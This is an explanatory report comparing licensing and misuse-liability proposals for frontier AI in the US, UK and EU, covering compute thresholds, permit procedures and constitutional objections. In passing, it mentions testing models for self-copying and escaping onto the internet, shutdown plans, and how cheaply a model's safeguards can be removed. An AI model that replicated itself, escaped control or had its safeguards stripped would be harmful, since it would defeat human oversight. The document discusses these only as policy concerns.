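# Licensing proposals for frontier AI in the US, UK and EU, and developers' liability for misuse by users

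## What licensing and misuse liability mean, and where the proposals came from

Frontier AI licensing proposals would require developers to get government permission to train or release the most capable AI models. Misuse liability makes a developer pay when someone else uses its model to do harm. In 2023 and 2024, politicians, companies and campaign groups in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union debated both ideas. The debate focused mainly on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. None of the three jurisdictions had enacted a general licence for frontier developers by December 2026.

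A licensing regime makes an activity unlawful until an official approves it. The developer has to persuade the official, who needs some way of telling a safe model from a dangerous one. Liability applies after harm has occurred, when a court decides who pays for the loss. The prospect of paying should make developers careful, but only if victims can prove their case and the developer has the money. That incentive is weaker for disasters large enough to bankrupt the company, which is one reason to want a licence as well.

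Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, wanted AI companies to face both licensing and liability. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a Senate hearing in May 2023, he points out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from a commission, whereas a person whose ladder fails can sue its maker.

### From disclosure to licence

Governments have milder tools than a licence, and much of the argument since 2023 has been about how strict a tool to use. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) treats disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as the four dominant American proposals. Self-certification also belongs on that list.

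Disclosure means telling the public something, as a listed company does in its annual report. The regulator can demand whatever is "material" without knowing much about the technology. Registration means telling the government, as the founders of a new company do when they file its name and address. With self-certification, the maker tests its own product against a standard and signs a declaration. Most toys on sale in the EU carry their CE safety mark on that basis. In an outside audit, someone else does the checking, as an accountant does with a listed company's books. The auditor can embarrass the company but usually cannot stop it from trading.

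A licensing requirement can keep a product off the market until a regulator approves it. Guha and colleagues give the example of a vaccine. The manufacturer sends the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and clinical studies, details of the manufacturing and a draft label. The agency reviews them and may inspect the factory. The company may not sell the vaccine until the agency approves it.

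Under registration, a developer may go ahead even if the government never replies, whereas under a licence it must wait for approval. A scheme's name is not a reliable guide to which kind it is. American pesticide "registration" is really a licence, because the agency weighs costs and benefits and can refuse.

A licence can cover a person, such as a lawyer, who can then take on any number of cases, or a single product, such as a vaccine. A licensed AI company could release any number of models, whereas a licence for each model would require the company to return to the regulator every time. Updates might need approval too, since, as Guha and colleagues note, developers keep changing models after release and a change can alter the risk. They also doubt that regulators can write good tests for a product with no particular use. A crash test works because it imitates real crashes, but a general-purpose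 model has no single typical accident that a test could imitate.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define "approval regulation" as a licence that depends at least partly on experiments meeting a required minimum. They conclude that a simple copy of the FDA's drug approval model would fit frontier AI badly.

### Who pays when a user does the harm

Suppose a man uses a chatbot to write a program that locks up a clinic's computers, and the clinic loses $1 million. He has only $10,000, so the clinic seeks compensation from the company that developed the underlying model.

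Under a negligence rule, the clinic must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, for example by skipping a test for malicious code that a careful competitor would have run, and that this failure caused the loss. If the developer ran every sensible test and the man still got round the safeguards, the clinic loses. Under strict liability, the clinic need not prove that anyone was careless, but it must still show a causal link between the model and the damage.

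Product liability is the law on defective goods. Under it, the clinic would argue that the model itself was defective, for instance because it lacked a safeguard that a reasonable design would have included. Such a claim can formally be one of strict liability but still depend on what a reasonable designer would have done, so it often falls between negligence and strict liability. The clinic may also have to persuade the court that software is a product.

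Joint and several liability concerns how much the victim can collect from each wrongdoer. Suppose the court puts 90% of the blame on the man and 10% on the developer. If each owes only their own share, the developer pays $100,000, the man pays the $10,000 he has, and the clinic is left $890,000 short. Under joint and several liability, the clinic can collect the whole $1 million from the developer. The developer may then pursue the man for his $900,000 share, but will recover at most $10,000. When the misuser is poor, missing or in prison, this rule can matter more to a developer than the standard of fault.

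### How licensing reached politics in 2023

Graham made his remarks on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate judiciary subcommittee. Graham asked whether tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT should need a licence, and Altman said that OpenAI had been calling for it. When another senator asked for specific reforms, Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and escaping onto the internet, and independent auditors would check the results.

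He also limited the proposal in ways that later summaries tend to omit. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licence was for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, and not for what models could do in 2023. He wanted smaller companies, researchers and open-source developers to stay outside the strict regime.

The other two witnesses only partly agreed with him. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, wanted a review like the FDA's, in which the developer would show that benefits outweigh harms. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency. When Graham pressed her on licences, she conceded that some tools might "potentially" need one.

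The witnesses were vaguer about liability. Several senators regretted Section 230, the American law that shields online platforms from most claims over what their users post, and did not want to repeat it for AI. Altman did not claim its protection. He said that companies like his bear a lot of responsibility for their tools, "but tool users do as well", and that a new framework was needed. When asked whether a person harmed by his product could sue OpenAI under existing law, he said the question was beyond his expertise. Montgomery was more definite, saying that IBM favoured a reasonable-care standard, which is close to negligence.

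Nine days later Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing power, published a policy paper called *Governing AI*. It endorsed Altman's call and went further. Under its plan, developers would need a licence for highly capable models, and would have to give advance notice of large training runs, assess risks and have outside experts test the models before release. Operators of the datacentres running those models would also need a licence.

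The second licence was largely a means of enforcing the first. Microsoft wanted datacentre operators to have a duty to know who their customers were, as banks do. The operators could then help a regulator confirm that a developer held the right permissions, and might also report any customer whose computing looked like a large training run. Microsoft had a commercial stake in this, since it ran such datacentres, including one in Iowa that it had built for OpenAI alone. But it said developers could also qualify for a licence with their own infrastructure.

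*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published in July, made the fullest argument. It starts from three difficulties: dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, developers struggle to stop people from misusing a model once it is in wide use, and models spread quickly through theft, leaks or open release. Its 24 listed contributors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though being listed did not imply agreement with every claim.

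The paper supports licensing more hesitantly than its reputation suggests. It begins with voluntary certification, which it considers insufficient alone, and then discusses a regulator with powers to investigate and fine. It turns to licensing last, for activities where the evidence points to large-scale harm and weaker measures look inadequate. It says that requiring licences for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

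They distinguish a licence to deploy a model widely, which resembles drug approval, from a licence to develop one, which is rarer. They defend the development licence because a thief can steal a model before release and a company may use it internally for months. They point to experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before anyone may fly them, even for research. They also concede that licensing could strengthen established companies, and suggest subsidies for small ones.

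Critics had already raised that danger. In June, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that malicious developers would ignore the rule, that falling training costs would require ever more intrusive surveillance of datacentres, and that a licence would entrench the few companies able to get one. Howard (2023) also warned of concentrated power in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. The argument about costs is strong for any fixed level of capability, which gets cheaper to reach each year. It is weaker for the newest models, because training them still takes a lot of hardware, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accepted that a licence might gain a few years.

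Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, had a different complaint about licensing. She feared it would become a "superficial checkbox exercise". In the institute's *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*, she worries that a licensed company would carry on as before without "any real liability when these systems go wrong".

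Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senators who had run the May hearing, combined licensing and liability in a framework for legislation. They announced it on 8 September 2023, and Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Under the five-paragraph text, which the legal archive AGORA holds as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an independent body would license developers of models like GPT-4. People harmed by AI could sue the companies, which could not use Section 230 as a defence. Four days after the announcement, Microsoft supported the licensing plan in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023).

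### What became of the proposals

No licensing law followed these proposals. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces events up to June 2026. The strictest state bills failed, and those that became law mostly require developers to write and publish a safety plan. Illinois went furthest among the recent state measures by requiring an outside audit, which is still less than a licence.

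The White House briefly considered something stronger in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model able to find thousands of software flaws unaided. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, described a process in which models would reach the public only after they had been "proven safe". The June order made such testing voluntary. That same month, according to CSIS, the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Those controls were binding, but they restricted access to two particular models and did not create a general duty to seek permission before building or releasing a model.

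The main proposals, and the laws that took their place, fared as follows.

| Proposal | Date | Jurisdiction | Kind of control | Liability rule | Fate by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Liability Directive | September 2022 | EU | None | Easier proof of fault in AI cases | European Commission withdrew it in 2025 |
| *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (white paper) | March 2023 | UK | Existing regulators, with central monitoring | No new rule | No licensing law followed |
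| Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act (Warren and Graham) | July 2023 | US | Licence for dominant online platforms | Duties of care for platforms | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | September 2023 | US | Licence from an independent body | Victims could sue; no Section 230 shield | No licensing law followed |
| Responsible Advanced AI Act (Center for AI Policy, a campaign group) | April 2024 | US | Permit for the riskiest models | New civil claims for severe harm | Congress never passed it |
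| SB 1047 | 2024 | California | Safety plan, shutdown ability and outside audit; no licence | Duty of reasonable care, with the state's attorney general as enforcer | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| AI Act | Law in 2024 | EU | Notification and risk assessment for the most capable models; no licence | Fines; compensation left to other laws | In force, with duties arriving in stages |
| New Product Liability Directive | Law in 2024 | EU | None | Strict liability for defective products, software included | Covers products new to the market after 9 December 2026 |
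| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616) | December 2024 | US | Federal review before release | Penalties; no new claim for victims | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 2025 | California and New York | Published safety plan and incident reports; no licence | State penalties; no new claim for victims | Governors signed both in 2025 |

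## Which models and developers would need permission

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework barely specified which developers would need a license. It referred only to "sophisticated general-purpose AI models (e.g., GPT-4)" and did not define "sophisticated". The Center for AI Policy welcomed the framework in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), and added that a statute would need specific criteria, which should be based on what a model can do as well as how much computing went into it.

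Most later drafters started from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on real numbers, and totals are written as powers of ten, such as 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. But it is only a rough proxy for danger, so drafters usually paired it with a second criterion, such as cost, capability, purpose or company size. California's SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act use similar thresholds, but only to decide which developers have duties less strict than licensing.

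### Where each proposal draws its line

The Center for AI Policy's proposed bill, *Model Legislation* (2024), gave capability the largest role. Zvi Mowshowitz's clause-by-clause commentary, *RTFB*, quotes its definitions. A system whose final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP began in the lowest of four tiers, "low-concern", and needed no permission. At 10^24 FLOP or more, it was "medium-concern", and the developer had to register the training plan and test the system every month. If the system scored 80% on any listed benchmark, it became "high-concern" and needed a permit, so training had to stop. A developer could therefore start a run lawfully and later need permission to finish it. The high tier also included any system with a capability that could pose a major security risk, and any system at or very near the frontier.

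The bill also offered a fast-track form of under two pages for narrow tools such as weather forecasting and fraud detection. Mowshowitz thought the 10^24 threshold was too low. He also doubted that the fast track should depend on a tool's purpose when the risk comes from what the underlying system can do.

Capability tests give companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings them under the law, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Compulsory monthly testing partly addresses this problem, provided the benchmarks are good.

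In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other senators took a simpler approach with S. 5616, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). It covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations, people in the United States could use it, and it was either general-purpose or designed for work on biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. The list of fields seems meant to cover specialist tools, such as protein-design models, but the compute threshold would have excluded them. The research group Epoch AI searched in mid-2025 for biology models above 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold, and found none.

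SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), used the same threshold of 10^26 operations but also required that training cost more than $100 million, at average cloud prices when training began. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that the cost test was a late amendment in response to critics who feared that 10^26 operations would soon be cheap. The two thresholds coincide when a dollar buys 10^18 operations. If prices then halved, a developer could use 2 × 10^26 operations before reaching $100 million. The cost test would therefore have exempted a growing number of ordinary models as computing got cheaper.

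The EU uses two training-compute thresholds. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and imposes heavier duties on its provider. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a later California bill, the EU regulator may consider a model's size, training data, cost, energy use, benchmark scores and reach, such as whether it has 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the regulator to models that these measures miss.

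None of these schemes covers models by use alone. When Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed SB 1047, he objected that the bill took no account of whether people used a system in high-risk settings or with sensitive data. But rules based on use can apply very broadly. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that covered AI systems with a material effect on access to opportunities and services such as jobs and loans. On their reading, a small firm that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write an assessment of the platform's algorithm.

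### A worked example

For an ordinary language model, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 comes from the operations each parameter is used in per token: about two (a multiplication and an addition) when the model processes the token, and about four more when the training software calculates how to adjust the parameter.

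Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. With the same number of tokens, a model with 70 billion parameters takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and one with 405 billion takes about 3.6 × 10^25.

| Line | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23: EU, general-purpose model | Above | Above | Above |
| 10^24: Center for AI Policy, end of the lowest tier | Below | Above | Above |
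| 10^25: EU, presumed systemic risk | Below | Below | Above |
| 10^26: S. 5616 and SB 1047 | Below | Below | Below |

These figures are realistic. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 3 models, which come in the same three sizes, took 7.2 × 10^23, 6.3 × 10^24 and 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. A model trained on the same amount of text would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to cross 10^26. Under the Center for AI Policy's bill, the largest Llama 3 model could still have needed a permit despite falling below that threshold, because it was close to the frontier when Meta released it in 2024.

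Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the only model Blumenthal and Hawley gave as an example, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. That is about a fifth of the 10^26 threshold in S. 5616 and SB 1047, which targeted the next generation of models.

For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the active parameters. A developer can also calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed they achieved. The European Commission (2025) allows both methods.

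### Why the lines age

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models at or above 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out another 22. At least three of the 33 were open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run: Llama 3.1 405B, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and Mistral Large 2. Only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26, had estimates above 10^26, and both were closed. Several others of the 33, including OpenAI's o3, had no estimate.

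Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027 (low case 10, high case 80). In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above that threshold by the end of 2028.

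The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers, so the assumption was still about right in mid-2025, though 12 is near the top of the range. Bertuzzi found that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so.

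Growth in hardware and spending drives these counts. Epoch AI's central forecast is that the largest training run will grow 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of the largest run would be only a tenth of the size of the largest run about 18 months later. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months.

Better algorithms cause the opposite error, because a capable model may fall below the threshold. The California committee's analysis lists DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, among its examples of modern frontier models. DeepSeek built it on a base model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training that base model took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Newsom had similarly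 warned in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 covered.

Developers have also shifted more computing from training models to running them. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, around the time of the veto, works through a problem before answering and does better on many tasks the longer it runs. Ball and Ramakrishnan think its smaller sibling, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold, although it beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both. Training totals exclude the computing used to answer questions, and capacity for it is growing fast. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

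Even the total computing used to train a model is hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the computing used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that the developer restarted from a checkpoint. Two states could answer differently, putting the same model above the threshold in one and below it in the other.

The newest models will probably exceed any threshold set today, as Ball and Ramakrishnan accept, so a fixed threshold is unlikely to miss the largest systems. It is more likely to cover many older designs while exempting small, efficient models that perform nearly as well.

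A regulator could correct for some of this by changing the threshold, but the proposals differ on who may change it and in which direction. SB 1047 let a state agency reset the compute figure starting in 2027. S. 5616 left the decision to Congress and had the Commerce Department make recommendations at least every two years. The Center for AI Policy's bill called for a yearly review of whether the high-concern thresholds were adequate. Mowshowitz objected that the review should also cover whether they were still necessary, because otherwise the rules would tend only to tighten.

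The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill that Republican congressman Jay Obernolte put forward in July 2026, sets an initial computing threshold of 10^26 (misprinted in the July text as "10✖26"). The Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it. The department would have to consider improvements in algorithms when it reviews the threshold, but these are mainly a reason to lower it, since they let developers reach the same capability with less computing.

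### When fine-tuning makes someone a developer

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data to change what it does. Many companies and hobbyists fine-tune models that someone else built, so a law also has to define when they count as developers.

S. 5616 defined a developer to include anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model, and it set no minimum for fine-tuning. On a literal reading, a student who downloaded such a model, adjusted it on rented hardware and posted the result online would first have had to run the federal evaluation and notify the Commerce Department.

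Under SB 1047's separate threshold for fine-tuning, a fine-tuned covered model became a new covered model, with a new responsible developer, only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Fine-tuning with less compute was meant to produce a "derivative" of the original. But, probably because of a drafting error, the definition of a derivative included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. On a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 was therefore neither a new covered model nor a derivative.

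In the EU, the threshold for modified models depends on the original model's training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover such modifications, and its *General FAQ* states that someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Since compute rises in proportion to the number of tokens, a company that retrained all of the 405-billion-parameter model would need more than 5 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, one fifteen-thousandth of the original training compute.

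Modifiers often do not know how much compute the original model took. The law firm Freshfields explains that the threshold is then a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The rule applies only to outsiders. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, notes that the original provider's later training counts as part of the same model, however much compute it uses, and that an outsider who exceeds the threshold is responsible only for the modification.

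For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the European and Californian thresholds are nearly the same, at 3.3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, the European threshold would be ten times higher, while California's would have stayed the same until the agency changed it.

Neither threshold measures how dangerous a modification is. Removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing, so someone who did so would stay far below both. S. 5616 was broad enough to cover that person, but it would also have covered every harmless hobbyist.

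### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to avoid most of these calculations by applying the law to companies rather than individual models. Their example would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House's science and technology office.

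Supporters of regulating AI developers as firms, rather than regulating each model, compare developers with banks. It makes sense to regulate drugs one at a time because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous through something its maker does after producing it. A bank's products can quickly become risky if the bank is badly run, so American law regulates many financial firms as firms. Some of the risks at an AI company also have little to do with any particular model. For example, a spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the security systems.

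Regulating the company rather than each model also makes it less important to decide which updates create a "new" model, since the company could report at regular intervals on whatever it was training or running. Legislators can understand spending more easily than training techniques, and a high enough spending threshold excludes small companies.

A company could try to avoid the rule by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this in banking and employment law, and that it would be easy to notice among the five to ten American companies at the frontier. But they admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to smaller developers. This is a realistic possibility, because the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026,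 according to Epoch AI. Company-based rules suit risks that arise inside the largest laboratories, but they do much less to prevent misuse by someone who downloads a capable model from a small developer.

Legislators have so far combined the two approaches. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. An earlier version set this threshold at $100 million. Developers below the $500 million threshold must still publish a shorter report on each model and report incidents. From 2027, a state department must advise the legislature every year on whether to change the definitions, and it may recommend criteria based on capability.

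The FRONTIER Act considers both revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months, again counting affiliates. A "large" developer has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, earned more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. The leading companies reach these sums quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, although spending on serving customers would not count.

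Because a developer must meet both tests, a laboratory with rich investors and almost no sales would not qualify even as "large", however much it spent and however capable its models were. It would fall outside the upper tier of SB 53 for the same reason. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover it because that test is based only on spending.

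## How the American proposals would grant, refuse and withdraw permission

Of the American proposals, the Center for AI Policy's Responsible Advanced AI Act of April 2024 described in the most detail how officials would review applications, decide them and hear appeals against refusals. Jason Green-Lowe, the group's director, argued in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that private AI companies "lack the right incentives to address this risk fully". The draft had no congressional sponsors when it came out, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in a LessWrong forum post, *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

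### An application under the Responsible Advanced AI Act

The bill would have created an agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, whose head the president would nominate and the Senate would confirm. According to Mowshowitz, senior officials could not own AI shares, have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years, or lobby for three years after leaving.

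A company with a "high-concern" system would have needed four kinds of permit. The table follows Mowshowitz's account of them.

| Permit | What it covers | Some of what the agency would score | When the company must apply again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One particular collection of hardware | Checks on customers, cybersecurity, protection against physical theft | It substantially changes or adds to the hardware |
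| Training | One system | Maximum intended capabilities, a theory predicting how they will develop, a plan to halt if the prediction fails | It adds features that the permit did not cover |
| Model weights | Possession of one set of weights | Protection against theft, limits on access, how dangerous the weights are | It wants to hold a different set |
| Deployment | The final version, for a specified set of users | Evidence that the model is "robustly aligned", plans to monitor it and shut it down, risk of helping with bioweapons or hacking | It substantially changes the model or the user base |

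A grandfather clause protected existing systems. For new ones, each permit covered so little that ordinary business could have required a steady flow of applications. Mowshowitz could not tell what counted as a new "feature" under the training permit. He asked Google's Gemini, which suggested that adding a button to clear the chat history might need a permit but making the model faster would not. He pointed out that the increase in speed matters more for safety.

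The agency would have judged each application as a whole, using scoring rubrics that it had to update at least once a year. Besides the items in the table, it would have scored the company's plans for insurance and for reporting incidents, its "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities", and its resources and reputation. It could also have required outside audits, break-in tests of the company's computer systems, liability insurance or a cap on computing power.

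But the bill set no pass mark. Mowshowitz imagined a company that gathers expensive resources, tries to score as highly as possible on everything, and still has no idea what might affect the decision. He thought the rubrics were a good start but wanted more of them to be hard requirements.

A panel of three human officials, whom the bill called "AI Judges", would have decided each application. The agency would have picked them at random and given them private technical evaluators to help. The panel could also have imposed conditions or asked for revisions. It had a target of 60 days, which the drafters accepted the agency might miss. A company that applied for its four permits one after another could therefore have waited 240 days even if every panel met the target, though it could presumably have made some of the applications together.

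A company that lost could appeal to a fixed board, which could consider the case afresh, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thought this was backwards, because approving a dangerous model is a worse mistake than refusing a safe one. Criminal courts give defendants several chances because they are more concerned to avoid convicting an innocent person. Jules Robins, who also read the bill, was happier with the structure, because a second official in the agency would have had legal standing to challenge the agency's head for being too lax.

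For "extremely high-concern" systems, the agency would have had 12 months to write a definition and 30 months to set the conditions for deployment. It would have had to consider, for example, whether the developer had a mathematical proof that the system was aligned, and whether the system was inherently unable to replicate by itself. Mowshowitz doubted that any system that deserved the label could meet such conditions with current methods; if so, the top tier would have been a ban until the science improved.

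A person who trained a model after the agency had refused a permit, knowingly broke a permit's conditions or lied on an application would have faced 10 to 25 years in prison. Someone who trained a model without ever applying would have committed only a misdemeanour, with a maximum sentence of one year. Mowshowitz pointed out that this gives developers who expect a refusal a reason not to apply.

The president could also have declared an AI emergency for up to a year, and Congress would have had to approve anything longer. During the emergency, the government could have suspended permits, seized model weights, restricted access to hardware or stopped all frontier development. Mowshowitz disliked emergency powers in general but could see no alternative for a model that posed an immediate threat. The power to stop all frontier development is much broader than that case requires, because it would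 also let the government stop developers whose models had raised no concerns.

### S. 5616: test, notify and wait for an objection

S. 5616, the Senate bill of December 2024, would have imposed its controls mainly at release, and required no permit for hardware, training or weights. A new office in the Commerce Department would have had a year to design an evaluation. The developer would have run it on its own model, then sent the office the results with written notice that it wanted to release the model.

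The evaluation covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. The office had to work out how far a person could get towards creating such a threat without a frontier model, and the evaluation would measure how much a model added to that baseline. If novices with a search engine completed 20% of the steps in a test exercise on handling a pathogen, and novices with the model completed 50%, the increase in risk would be 30 percentage points. The office would then have had to decide whether the developer's safeguards dealt with that increase. The bill barred the office from requiring tests for any other kind of risk.

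An under secretary of commerce could then choose to review the results. Any review had to finish within 90 days after the office accepted the notice, and the under secretary had another five days to tell the developer the outcome. The under secretary could prohibit release only if the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks of those five kinds to national security, and had to explain any prohibition and give technical feedback where appropriate.

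S. 5616 would have made release unlawful only for models that the under secretary had prohibited. A developer could therefore go ahead if the office never opened a review, or opened one and let the deadline pass. The effect is close to a presumption of approval, although the bill contains no clause that presumes it.

The text does not clearly require the developer to wait 90 days either. It requires the evaluation and the notice, and allows the commerce secretary to set timelines by regulation. Without such a regulation, a company could arguably have given notice and released the model the next day. A later prohibition would do little about weights that people had already downloaded.

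After a prohibition, the developer could submit new material and demand another review, which the office had to finish within 90 days. It could also appeal to the commerce secretary, who had 90 days to decide. A company that used both routes in turn might have waited about 280 days from its first notice (95 + 95 + 90), plus the time to prepare its papers. Knowingly releasing a prohibited model carried up to ten years in prison, and any breach of the Act could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day.

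The prohibition in S. 5616 applied only when a model left the developer's custody, so a company could have kept using a prohibited model internally. The bill also had no procedure for recalling a model that passed review and later proved dangerous. It is best described as compulsory testing with a power to stop a release. A regulation that made every developer wait for an answer would have brought it much closer to a licence.

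### Two licences with less detail

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of September 2023 proposes a licence but sets out almost no procedure for it. According to the text in AGORA, a developer would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and the reporting of adverse incidents to qualify. The oversight body could audit applicants, and the senators suggested that state attorneys general might share its enforcement powers. The framework also covered models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition.

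These conditions concern how a company is run, so one licence would presumably have covered all of a firm's models. The senators did not specify how long a decision would take, what test score would justify a refusal, or where a rejected company could appeal. They used "register" and "license" almost interchangeably, but they proposed more than registration, because a company would have had to meet conditions to qualify.

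New York legislators also considered a true licence, but for risky software in general rather than for frontier models. The New York State Senate's summary of *Assembly Bill A8195* (2023) describes an "advanced artificial intelligence licensing act" that would require the registration and licensing of high-risk advanced AI systems, along with an ethical code of conduct. The bill starts from a very broad definition, which covers any software that autonomously performs functions "traditionally requiring human intelligence". On its face, that includes a chess program, so the law's scope would have depended mostly on the meaning of "high-risk". The bill also provided for an advisory council, licence fees, penalties and formal hearings.

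### Is a permit a prior restraint on speech?

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the Center for AI Policy's bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint is an official ban on speech before it occurs, and American courts are more suspicious of it than of punishment afterwards. Mowshowitz replied that critics like Duffield "cry wolf all the time", but granted that they often point to real problems.

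The objection depends first on whether releasing a model is speech. American courts have protected computer source code as expression, since programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. A file of billions of parameters is a harder case because nobody can read it. The text a model produces looks more like speech, but requiring a permit to release the model would not ban any particular sentence.

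The Supreme Court has allowed some permit schemes even where speech is involved. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), on film censorship, it required the censor to bear the burden of proof, hold up a film only briefly and get a prompt decision from a court. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), on permits for large events in parks, it accepted looser procedures because the city was not judging what anyone would say. It still required adequate standards to limit officials' discretion and a way for applicants to challenge refusals in court.

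Under those cases, the Responsible Advanced AI Act was most open to challenge where it let officials score a company's reputation without a pass mark. S. 5616 set a clearer standard because it gave the under secretary only one ground for refusal. But its evaluation examined what a model could output about subjects such as biology, which a judge might see as a review of content. It also sent appeals to the commerce secretary and did not mention the courts, though general administrative law would probably have let a developer sue. Duffield's charge is too broad to apply to all permits, but it would have seriously threatened this bill.

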